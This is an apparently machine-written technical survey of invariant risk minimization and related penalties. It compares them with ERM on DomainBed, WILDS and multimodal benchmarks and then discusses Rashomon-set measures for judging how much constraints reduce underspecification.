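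For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that almost satisfies the penalised objective and still fails. They define a region around the typical spurious features of each training environment. The model uses only the invariant features inside these regions and behaves like ERM outside them. Almost no training examples fall outside, so the penalty is tiny. With 200 spurious dimensions and regions extending about 1.4 times the typical distance from the centre, their bound implies that fewer than one example in 70 billion falls outside. But in a new environment that is far enough away, nearly every example falls outside, and the model is almost always wrong if the spurious correlations have reversed.

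Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. That goes further than the theorem, which shows that a model can be practically indistinguishable from the truly invariant one on the training data without being truly invariant itself. The theorem does not show that training would find such a model, and Kamath and colleagues add that the example relies on environments that barely overlap. But because such a model exists, IRM still leaves the pipeline underspecified.

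### An invariance that the penalty misses

The failure that Kamath and colleagues found does not depend on too little data or too few environments. They changed the numbers in a simplified Colored MNIST so that shape predicts the label 90% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and, as before, 10% at test. The outputs below are for an image whose shape indicates the label +1, and the losses assume unlimited data.

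| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero because the penalty depends only on an average. When shape and colour agree, the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second, so the model's output of 0.96 is slightly too high. When they disagree, the average label is 0.38 and 0.50, so the output of 0.29 is too low. The two errors cancel in the derivative for each environment. Exact IRM rules out this solution because it requires the output to match the average label separately in each case.

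Kamath and colleagues show that adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because the result is the same for any number of environments in which colour is right more than 72% of the time. All three predictors follow the shape whenever it conflicts with colour, so they have the same 90% accuracy at test, but their confidence suffers. IRMv1 is most confident when shape and colour agree, and at test it is right in only half of those cases. With real networks the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on this version of the task.

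Sampling error can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might. The shape then predicted the label 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, and the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was the useless one that always outputs zero. A very large λ can therefore make a model useless when a moderate λ would have improved it, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

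### Where IRM has an advantage

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the best theoretical case for IRM in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They calculated how many examples IRM and empirical risk minimization each need to get close to the predictor that works in all environments, and found that the numbers depend on why the environments differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs varies between environments, but the same input always has the same average label, as is roughly the case when people label photographs by looking at them. ERM and IRM then arrive at the same model given enough data, and they need about the same number of examples. With a million candidate models and 95% confidence, the number of examples sufficient for IRM is about 4% higher than for ERM, provided the number of candidates dominates the bound.

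The methods differ if the input contains effects of the label, or if a hidden factor influences both. For example, a biopsy result does not come from the X-ray, and the X-ray may show a drain that doctors inserted because of the disease. Here ERM remains biased however much data it has. IRM approaches the right model for linear relations and for polynomial ones. The environments have to be diverse enough, though, and for polynomials of degree p in n inputs their number must grow on the order of n^p. With ten inputs and squared terms, that means something like a hundred environments. (An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the proof for the linear case, which Ahuja and colleagues have since corrected without changing their main findings.)

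They tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. IRM had lower test error than ERM on the three versions in which colour depended on the label, the label noise or both. When colour depended on the label noise, IRM's error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

The fourth version used covariate shift. The labels had no noise, and colour was associated with them only because of how the researchers selected the images. This version comes closest to underspecification, since a model that classifies the shapes perfectly already has the lowest possible training loss. IRM and ERM did about equally well on it.

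### Other penalties

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM but measure invariance differently. Risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises the variance of the loss across environments:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

In the example that defeats IRMv1, V-REx with a large enough λ favours the shape predictor, with losses of 0.18 and 0.18, over the IRMv1 solution, with losses of 0.15 and 0.17. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) describes another difference that matters early in training, when a feature's weight β is still small. If the environments start with equal losses, the V-REx penalty is roughly β² times the variance of the feature's association with the label across environments, while the IRMv1 penalty is β² times the average squared association. In the original Colored MNIST, the V-REx penalty is 0 for shape and 0.01β² for colour, while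 the IRMv1 penalty is 0.25β² for shape and 0.50β² for colour. IRMv1 therefore penalises a new feature even if it is perfectly stable, which may help explain why strong penalties push models towards a constant output.

Requiring equal loss in every environment is different from requiring an equal relation, and it can count against the correct rule. In the regression with a cause and an effect, the correct rule has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the outcome is noisier in the second, so V-REx penalises it. Recent applied papers still describe V-REx as the more practical method. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, calls it more stable than matching gradients and often more robust, and Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, also describe it as more stable in practice.

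*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) connects V-REx to quantile risk minimization, in which the developer chooses an interpretable parameter, α. The method treats environments as random draws and minimises a loss level that a share α of them should stay below. If losses are normally distributed across environments, the level for α = 0.95 is the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations. In the original Colored MNIST, this level is 0.37 for the colour predictor and 0.375 for the shape predictor, so colour is the better choice. At α = 0.99, the level for colour rises to 0.42 and shape becomes the better choice. As α approaches 1, the method converges under certain assumptions to the best predictor with equal loss in every environment. A developer can discuss α with a hospital more easily than a bare λ, but two environments, or even ten, are very few for estimating a 99% level.

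Huh and Baidya (2022) address the flaw in IRMv1 in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. For an output o and a squared loss, IRMv1 requires the average of o·y to equal the average of o² in each environment, but the average of o² changes between environments. Their method, MRI, requires the average of o·y to be the same in every environment. If o = a·shape + b·colour in the example that defeats IRMv1, this average is 0.8a + 0.6b in the first environment and 0.8a + 0.5b in the second, so b must be zero for the two to be equal. They prove that a simplified version of MRI removes all spurious features from linear models if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are diverse enough. They also report near-optimal results on image problems, far better than those of IRMv1.

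Their proposal uses the augmented Lagrangian method for optimisation. A plain penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training unstable. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a term that accumulates the remaining violation from step to step, so the weight can stay at around 10.

MRI has its own weakness, because it assumes that the model's average output for a given label should not vary between environments. If one hospital sees more advanced tumours than another, a good model should give that hospital's cancer patients higher scores, but MRI would penalise this. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection to older methods that match the distribution of features for each label.

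Information-bottleneck IRM adds a penalty on how much information the representation carries about the input. Among representations that satisfy IRM equally well, the penalty favors the more compressed one. This helps if the spurious feature is an unneeded addition to the invariant one, but it could backfire if the spurious feature alone is enough and simpler to encode. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the method kept predicted probabilities consistently in line with actual frequencies across data sources. It also cites a study of language inference in which ordinary IRM did little better than ERM.

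### Choosing the environments

All these methods take the division into environments as given. A random division is useless because every part has the same distribution, so correlations vary only by chance. Dividing the data by a recorded variable makes the parts differ, but it can destroy the relation the developer wants to keep. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain blood pressure have a heart attack, and the developer separates long hospital stays from short ones. Heart attacks lengthen stays, so the rate at that blood pressure might be 60% among the long stays and 10% among the short ones. IRM would then treat blood pressure, a causal feature, as spurious.

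Dividing the data by hospital can fail in two ways, although it looks safer. If every hospital puts a ruler beside suspicious moles, the relation between the ruler and cancer is stable, so IRM keeps the ruler as a predictor. If two hospitals diagnose the same disease by different criteria, the relation between the symptoms and the label changes, and IRM may discard the symptoms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists environment labels that do not expose the mechanism as one reason such methods fail.

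Choosing environments therefore means assuming that the features the model should use have the same relation to the label in every environment, and that this relation varies for each feature it should ignore. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states this assumption for text classification and builds environments in which a shortcut varies in strength. The experimenters can do this because they know the shortcut, but a developer who knows it could often remove it by augmentation instead. IRM is appealing because it might find shortcuts nobody has listed.

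In work on language models, choosing the environments can take a lot of interpretation. Cheng et al. construct groups of logically equivalent problems to serve as environments, because reasoning data sets do not come divided that way. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats categories of error in wrong solutions as environments to explain why training on varied mistakes can help a model with unfamiliar problems. It argues that sharing one output layer across the environments encourages features that are useful in all of them. But ordinary training on pooled data also uses a single output layer, and sharing that layer does not ensure that it is optimal for each category of error separately, as IRM requires.

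*Against All Likelihood* (2026) compares environments to the transformations in a physical invariance, and describes the relation between a cause and its effect as one that holds under every admissible transformation. Physics determines which transformations of a molecule are admissible, such as rotations, but when the environments are hospitals, the developer decides. A low IRM penalty does not confirm that the developer decided correctly, because it shows only that some representation looks invariant across the chosen environments.

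Where the intended features are measurable, the developer can test part of the claim by fitting a separate model on them in each environment and comparing the results. If blood pressure predicts heart attacks differently in two hospitals, at least one assumption is wrong. This test is seldom possible for images, where the data record pixels rather than the intended features. The test also covers only the training environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many environments from one part of a continuous range can share an invariance that fails in the rest of the range. They can rule this out under some conditions if the distributions vary smoothly enough that their behaviour in one part of the range determines their behaviour in the rest, but a developer with data from five hospitals cannot check that.

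## Why plain empirical risk minimization often does as well

A developer with data from five hospitals can train with IRM or a related method, or can pool the records and use ERM. For years, papers proposing methods for unfamiliar environments reported that their methods beat ERM, but the papers used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the methods under equal conditions, and most of their advantage over ERM disappeared.

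### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test bed, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets, each with several environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. Each run trains on all but one environment and measures accuracy on the one left out. They compared nine algorithms, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

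The table gives average accuracy over the seven data sets for five of the algorithms, under three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. CORAL and MMD push the network's features towards the same distribution in every environment. Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

| Algorithm | Chosen on held-out training data | Chosen by leaving out one training environment | Chosen on the hidden environment |
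|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

None of the nine algorithms beat ERM by more than one point in any column. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the data sets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%.

On every dataset except the two digit datasets, the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and were trained on random crops, flips and colour changes. They therefore acquired some invariances whichever algorithm was used, including ERM. The experiment shows that using the environment labels added little to that, but it doesn't show that invariance is unimportant.

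Colored MNIST is the clear exception. When settings were chosen using the hidden environment, IRM reached 70.2% on it and ERM 58.5%. On the other six data sets, IRM was almost two points behind ERM on average, so its 69.2% in the last column is respectable only because of one artificial data set in which the shortcut reverses.

### Choosing a model without data from the target environment

IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using held-out data from the training environments. IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ERM 52.0% across the three choices of hidden environment. This happened because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does when the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours. Even if some strength of the IRM penalty produces a model that relies on shape, that model will score lower in validation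 than one that relies on colour.

A developer can also choose settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, training on the rest, testing on the one left out, and picking the settings with the best average. This seems to imitate the final test more closely, but it works poorly on Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. One is reserved for the final test, so leaving out another means training on just one. IRM then has no second environment for comparison, and the results can't show which penalty would work when training on two. With this method, IRM scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2%, both worse than guessing.

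Choosing settings by validation on pooled training data assumes that the target resembles those data. Validation on left-out environments assumes that the target comes from the same wider collection of environments. A third method, validation on the target itself, needs labelled target data, which the developer by definition doesn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat choosing the settings as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they call an algorithm incomplete if it comes without a way to do it.

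This gap affects ERM too. On Terra Incognita, its accuracy was 47.2% with settings chosen on the training cameras and 52.7% with settings chosen on the hidden camera. Better settings were available, but the data from the training cameras did not identify them. However, part of such a gain may come from fitting one particular target. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found on one group of photographs that choosing settings on the hidden environment added 1.26 points when the settings had to suit one environment, but 0.72 when they had to suit three.

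### Later comparisons

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, collects distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one of its tasks, a model predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews by people who do not appear in the training data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the results on the public leaderboard, where ERM has an average accuracy of 72.0% and IRM 70.3%. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, where the model does worse on only a tenth of reviewers, ERM's accuracy is 54.2% and IRM's is 52.4%. LISA, which the paper lists as the best published method, scores 54.7% on this measure, but its 0.5-point lead over ERM is smaller than the 0.8-point uncertainty in ERM's figure.

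The ERM baseline has also improved. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) raised ERM's average accuracy on five DomainBed data sets from 64.2% to 68.9%, while adding CORAL to the older ERM gave only 64.5%. The recipe trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then retrains on all the data, including the validation data. It also starts from better pretrained weights and averages the network's weights during training. None of these steps penalises differences between environments. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose further, from 61.1% to 78.6%, though much of that gain may come from better pretrained weights.

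In the May 2026 benchmark *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues extend the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on three kinds of task and compared ERM with eight specialised methods. One of these, JAT, directly attempts invariance by training the features so that a second network cannot tell which environment they came from. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target environment itself.

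| Task | ERM | JAT | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

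Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal and stress that no method is best everywhere. MBCD, for example, was best on the kitchen videos but last on the motors. "Marginal" fits the sentiment results but not the eight-point gain on motor faults. JAT and MOOSA also both had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that involved training on several environments, counting every combination of inputs. JAT's lead ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 points. The ten comparisons overlap heavily, because eight use the same two sets of videos. The main results also omit the spread across random seeds, so leads of half a point may be due to chance.

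MOOSA's lead on the motors is the largest of these, but MOOSA works by training the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and balancing the influence of the inputs, not by using an invariance penalty. Colored MNIST is still the clearest win for a method that infers invariance from environments. The gains over ordinary training were much larger where the developer knew the invariance beforehand, as with relative humidity in the climate models.

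### Too few environments to identify what is invariant

PACS provides only three environments for training, but photographs, paintings and cartoons differ in colour, outline, texture and background. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires more environments than spurious dimensions, so IRM is not guaranteed to find the invariant features on such data.

A penalty can also do harm. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) separate the conditions that are necessary for a model to be optimal in every environment from those that are sufficient. The model must be optimal in every training environment, and its representation must keep all the information in the input about the invariant features. Guaranteeing success takes a further condition, such as a representation that responds only to the invariant features, or training environments that cover every combination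 of causal and spurious factors. Nobody can verify these further conditions from a few environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that the usual methods pursue them anyway and may violate the necessary conditions in the process.

A representation that has lost useful information can still pass a test of invariance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) proves that a model using only some of the causal features can look invariant in training and fail in a new domain. Suppose that age and blood pressure both influence heart attacks, and that the training hospitals have patients of similar ages. The relation between blood pressure and heart attacks is then much the same in all of them, so a model that ignores age seems invariant. It will underestimate the risk in a hospital with older patients.

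This account fits one of the field's more consistent findings, that averaging models helps. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, ranked first in all three of Yu and colleagues' main comparisons, two to three points above ERM. According to Vuong and colleagues, ensembles and weight averaging make a model more likely to keep information about the invariant features.

IRM did worse than ERM even on the Amazon task, which has 1,252 reviewers in its training set, so a shortage of environments cannot be the whole explanation. The relation between text and rating may not be invariant, because reviewers differ in how they assign stars.

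### Shifts too mild to punish a shortcut

Avoiding a shortcut improves accuracy only if the shortcut becomes much less reliable in the new environment. On the original Colored MNIST, the ideal ERM model predicts from colour, so it is right in a new environment as often as colour is. A model that predicts from shape stays at 75% accuracy. If colour is right 80% of the time, ERM is five points more accurate than the shape model. If colour is right 70% of the time, ERM is five points less accurate, and at 10%, the value in the original test, it is 65 points less accurate.

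This is the basis for the main defence of invariance methods, which is that many benchmarks cannot show their benefit. Suppose each model in a series follows colour on more of the images where the two cues disagree, so that training accuracy rises from 75% to 85% across the series. Accuracy in a new environment also rises, from 75% to 80%, if colour is right 80% of the time there, but falls to 70% if colour is right 70% of the time. When accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rises together across models, the benchmark may therefore lack a shift that would penalise the shortcut, in which case ERM will score highest whether or not it relies on the shortcut.

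Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in DomainBed, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image. Most of DomainBed therefore seems close to covariate shift, for which Ahuja and colleagues predict that ERM and IRM arrive at the same model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that standard techniques for raising accuracy on data from the training environments were very effective on the held-out environments. They ask whether these are the right data sets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect a few labelled cartoons.

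The reply has limits. Accuracy on the training domains and accuracy under shift can also rise together because some networks are better in general, for instance through more pretraining, even if all of them rely on the same harmful shortcut. Exposing the shortcut would require comparing models with equal training accuracy that rely on it to different degrees. A mild shift may also be realistic. If the next hospital resembles the last five, the shortcut still helps, and ERM is the better choice for that hospital. Developers can use a benchmark of mild shifts to choose a model for similar conditions, but not to predict what happens when the shortcut reverses.

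### Pretraining and overlap with the test data

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy in hidden environments comes from pretraining. They froze the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained only the last layer on the new data. The frozen features did best where the hidden environment most resembled ImageNet. On PACS photographs, this method worked as well as training the whole network (97.7% versus 97.4% accuracy), and on the household objects of Office-Home it worked better (67.9% versus 65.5%). On PACS sketches, which look nothing like ImageNet, it reached only 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

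Such a test partly measures what the network knew beforehand. To reduce this overlap, Yu and colleagues replaced the pretrained networks with ones that had learned from images without category labels. The advantage of frozen features on Office-Home disappeared, and the ranking of the algorithms changed. Fishr, an invariance method, fell from third place to eighth with one such network and to sixth with another. IRM did not benefit much, averaging 65.5% and 71.6% with the two networks, against 65.7% and 71.8% for ERM. The overlap had distorted the comparison between algorithms, but reducing it did not reveal an advantage for IRM.

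Larger pretrained models leave invariance methods even less error to remove. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features from a large version of CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions on the web, and obtained 98.6% accuracy on PACS, compared with the 67.3% that Yu and colleagues obtained with frozen ResNet-50 features. The web has many sketches and cartoons, so CLIP had probably seen these styles in training, and its high accuracy may not show that it generalises to unfamiliar ones.

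That does not hold for every task. Dong and colleagues applied pretrained models to their videos without further training. On actions by people, animals and cartoons, the large CLIP reached 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method. On the kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, it reached only 33.0%. The best of the other pretrained models, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached 39.7%, while a model trained with ERM on videos from other kitchens reached 59.8%. CLIP dates from 2021 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, so newer models may do better. But there is no obvious reason why web data should supply the invariances needed for tasks that use, say, motor vibration data.

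### Penalties that are hard to optimise

Some methods trail ERM because their training has not worked properly. On DomainNet, the largest data set in DomainBed, ERM scores 40.9% on the public leaderboard, IRM 33.9% and MMD 23.4%. Yu and colleagues noticed that training had not converged after the usual 5,000 steps, so they allowed 15,000. They also lowered the range of penalty weights for MMD because its training loss was not falling. In their comparison, which used a ResNet-50, ERM scored 39.3%, IRM 39.1% and MMD 39.3%.

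The pretraining and the choice of test environments changed at the same time, so the longer training may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that the large deficits came from the training procedure rather than from the idea of invariance. Better optimisation brought IRM and MMD level with ERM but not ahead of it, so poor optimisation explains why they sometimes do much worse than ERM, but not why they rarely do better.

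### When pooling is the right thing to do

Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of when ERM on pooled data is the best possible method and when it cannot be. They compare a classifier that receives only the input x with one that also receives metadata m, which is information about the environment, such as a description of the hospital or other texts by the same reviewer. The lowest achievable error rates of the two classifiers are R_pool and R_info, respectively. Extra information can't raise the lowest achievable error, so R_info is never larger than R_pool.

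If one rule gives the best answer in every environment, pooling the data from all environments achieves the lowest possible error, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model. For example, a horse is a horse in both a photograph and a sketch, so knowing the style adds nothing to what the image already shows. Knowing the style can still help a less flexible model a little. This matches experiments on PACS, where adding a short description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with one small pretrained network but made no difference with the large CLIP model.

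Under posterior drift, by contrast, the right answer for the same input changes with the environment. Suppose that half of all annotators belong to a group that calls a certain sentence positive 80% of the time, and half to a group that does so 20% of the time. In the pooled data the sentence is positive half the time, so any answer is wrong in 50% of cases. A classifier that knows the group is wrong in 20%. Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this gain:

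$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{info}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

Here γ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers once the metadata are known. The term ε is the probability that two independent draws of the metadata for the same input have different best answers. In the example γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 15 points, and the actual gain is 30 points.

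IRM cannot achieve this gain either, because it too predicts from the input alone. On a collection of sentences about which annotators often disagreed, ERM scored 49.1% and IRM 48.1%, while ERM with a demographic profile of the annotator scored 90.5%. That improvement is surprisingly large for facts such as age and region, and a detailed profile may come close to identifying a single person, so the result needs an independent check. On the Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

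The theory helps explain why ERM is hard to beat on image benchmarks, but it does not justify pooling data from different environments in every case. It averages the error over environments drawn from the same source as the training environments, so it gives no guarantee for a hospital unlike any of them. It also concerns the best possible classifier, whereas a pipeline trained on limited data can still be underspecified.

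### Equal averages and unequal behaviour

ERM averages 69.9% accuracy on motor faults, but it scores only 42% under one operating condition and 76% to 84% under the other three. MBCD has almost the same average, at 69.1%, and almost the same accuracy under the hardest condition. Under another condition, however, it scores 71% where ERM scores 77%, a difference that would matter to an engineer whose motors run under that condition. MOOSA raises the worst result from 42% to 51%, which is a real improvement but still far too low for a safety check.

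Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that averages over environments can hide this kind of failure. They report that their own method is competitive with others on average and better in the worst environment. The studies above vary in how much detail they report. Dong and colleagues give the accuracy for each target environment, and WILDS ranks methods on the Amazon task by accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers. DomainBed's headline results are averages, and its results for individual environments are in an appendix.

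Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model behaves when it is wrong. On the videos of people, animals and cartoons, ERM has an average accuracy of 68.9% and the CMRF method 69.4%. Dong and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake 81% of the time for ERM and 79% for CMRF. CMRF was better at recognising videos from outside the task altogether. Blurring the videos reduced the methods' accuracy by 8 to 13 points and changed their ranking.

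Variation between runs receives less attention. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report standard errors over three repetitions. On DomainNet, these were 0.2 points for ERM and 1.9 for IRM, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 and 3.3 points. Accuracy therefore varied about ten times as much with IRM, even though its penalty is meant to constrain the model's behaviour. Each repetition also used new hyperparameters and a new split of the data, so the random seed is only one possible cause, and three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the variation.

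Even a small spread in accuracy would not show that the runs had produced the same model. Two classifiers that each label 70% of the images in a new environment correctly may be right on the same images, or the images they both get right may make up as little as 40% of the total.

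## Measuring how far constraints shrink the set of acceptable models

To tell whether a constraint has reduced underspecification, the developer has to compare the sets of near-optimal models, called Rashomon sets, before and after adding it. Comparing accuracy is not enough. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes three properties: the number of near-optimal models, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different inputs. A constraint can change one of these and leave the others almost unchanged.

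### Size and disagreement

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, set out most of the common measures. The Rashomon ratio concerns size. It is the share of the model class's volume, measured in parameter space, that the Rashomon set occupies:

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal R_\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(H)}$$

Ambiguity and discrepancy concern disagreement. Ambiguity A is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts a reference model ĥ. Discrepancy D is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced ĥ with one other model from the set:

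$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\mathbb 1\big[h(x_i)\ne\hat h(x_i)\big],\qquad D=\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[h(x_i)\ne\hat h(x_i)\big]$$

𝟙 equals 1 if the models differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose a bank has ten loan applicants, a reference model and three equally accurate alternatives. Each alternative reverses the decision for two applicants, and no two alternatives reverse the same applicant's decision. Ambiguity is then 60% and discrepancy is 20%.

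Other measures use scores instead of decisions. The viable prediction range at an input x is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that models in the set give it:

$$V(x)=\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}h(x)-\min_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}h(x)$$

Rashomon capacity extends this idea to any number of categories. If h(x) is a model's list of probabilities for c categories, the capacity is

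$$m(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\ \mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here P assigns weights to the models, and q is the compromise forecast closest to the weighted models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2, measures how far each model is from q, and C is the spread under the weights that maximize it. The capacity is 1 if all models give the same probabilities. It reaches c if, for every category, some model assigns it probability 1.

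With two categories and scores that run from 0.1 to 0.9, the capacity is about 1.44. If the scores run only from 0.49 to 0.51, it is 1.0002, although the decisions still conflict at a threshold of 0.5. Hsu and Calmon argue that measures based on decisions exaggerate multiplicity in such cases. Their argument is fair if a loan officer sees the score. But if the bank acts on the decision alone, whether the applicant gets the loan still depends on which model the bank uses.

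### Two identical sensors

Suppose a model predicts a quantity from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, which were always equal in training. Every model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then makes the same predictions on the training data. Suppose these predictions are all correct, and let w₁ lie between −1 and 2. If the sensors later read 1 and −1, the prediction is w₁ − w₂, or 2w₁ − 1.

| Requirement | Possible w₁ | Predictions at (1, −1) | Viable prediction range |
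|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 2 | −3 to 3 | 6 |
| Reversing both readings reverses the prediction | −1 to 2 | −3 to 3 | 6 |
| No negative weights | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Ignore x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignore x₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Swapping the readings changes nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The requirement in the second row removes no models because every linear model of this form already meets it. The last three requirements are invariances that each leave exactly one model, but the three models predict 1, −1 and 0. If only the second sensor works, the right answer is −1, and a developer who required the model to ignore x₂ has removed all disagreement and guaranteed an error. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) warns of this problem in systems that send doubtful cases to a human expert. If near-optimal models agree on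 a wrong answer, a check based on their agreement won't send the case to the expert.

Ordinary held-out inputs also have x₁ = x₂, so computing the viable prediction range on them would give zero in every row and make the table useless. To find out what a constraint does off-distribution, a developer has to compute the measures on off-distribution inputs, which don't need labels.

The Rashomon ratio can be misleading here too. If both weights can vary between −1 and 2, and the accepted mean squared error is at most 0.01 on readings whose mean square is 1, then w₁ + w₂ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. The accepted models fill 6.6% of the square of possible weights. If the model must ignore x₂, only w₁ can vary, and the accepted values fill 6.7% of its range. The constraint reduces the range of predictions at (1, −1) from 6 to 0.2, but the ratio rises slightly because the model class shrinks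 along with the accepted set. Dividing by the area of the original class instead would give zero, as it would for any exact invariance that fixes a weight, even if that weight had no effect on the predictions in question.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

A sound comparison uses one loss threshold. The developer chooses a number t, for instance the best loss of the unconstrained class plus ε, and keeps it, the loss function and the data unchanged when the constraint comes in. If K is the collection of models that satisfy the constraint, then

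$$\mathcal R_{\text{after}}=\{h\in H\cap K:\ L(h)\le t\}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal R_{\text{before}}=\{h\in H:\ L(h)\le t\}$$

Every model in the constrained set was already in the original one, so the largest disagreement between any two models cannot rise. In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues list ambiguity, discrepancy, viable prediction range and Rashomon capacity as measures that never increase when the set shrinks. Discrepancy, however, depends on the reference model and can rise if that model changes. If a constraint removes the bank's reference model and one of the three alternatives replaces it, discrepancy rises from 20% to 40%, because any two alternatives differ on four applicants. Taking the maximum over all pairs of models avoids this and gives 40% both before and after. Ambiguity is 60% with either reference.

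The guarantee also fails if the developer measures the tolerance from the best constrained model. Suppose four models are available and the tolerance is 0.02.

| Model | Satisfies the constraint | Loss | Predicted risk for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.10 | 30% |
| B | No | 0.11 | 40% |
| C | Yes | 0.14 | 10% |
| D | Yes | 0.15 | 80% |

Without the constraint, the set contains A and B, and the viable prediction range is 10 points. With the constraint, the best loss is 0.14, so a tolerance measured from that loss admits C and D, and the range becomes 70 points. The increase comes from the higher threshold, because C and D were also available without the constraint but the first threshold excluded them. At a common threshold of 0.16, the range is 70 points with or without the constraint. At 0.12, the constrained set is empty, which means that the requirement conflicts with the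 data. The developer can then accept a higher loss, but has to recompute the unconstrained set at that loss too.

Data augmentation replaces the loss, so models with a low augmented loss are not necessarily a subset of those with a low plain loss. To measure how far augmentation shrinks the set of acceptable models, a developer can keep the threshold on the plain loss and add a second one on the augmented loss.

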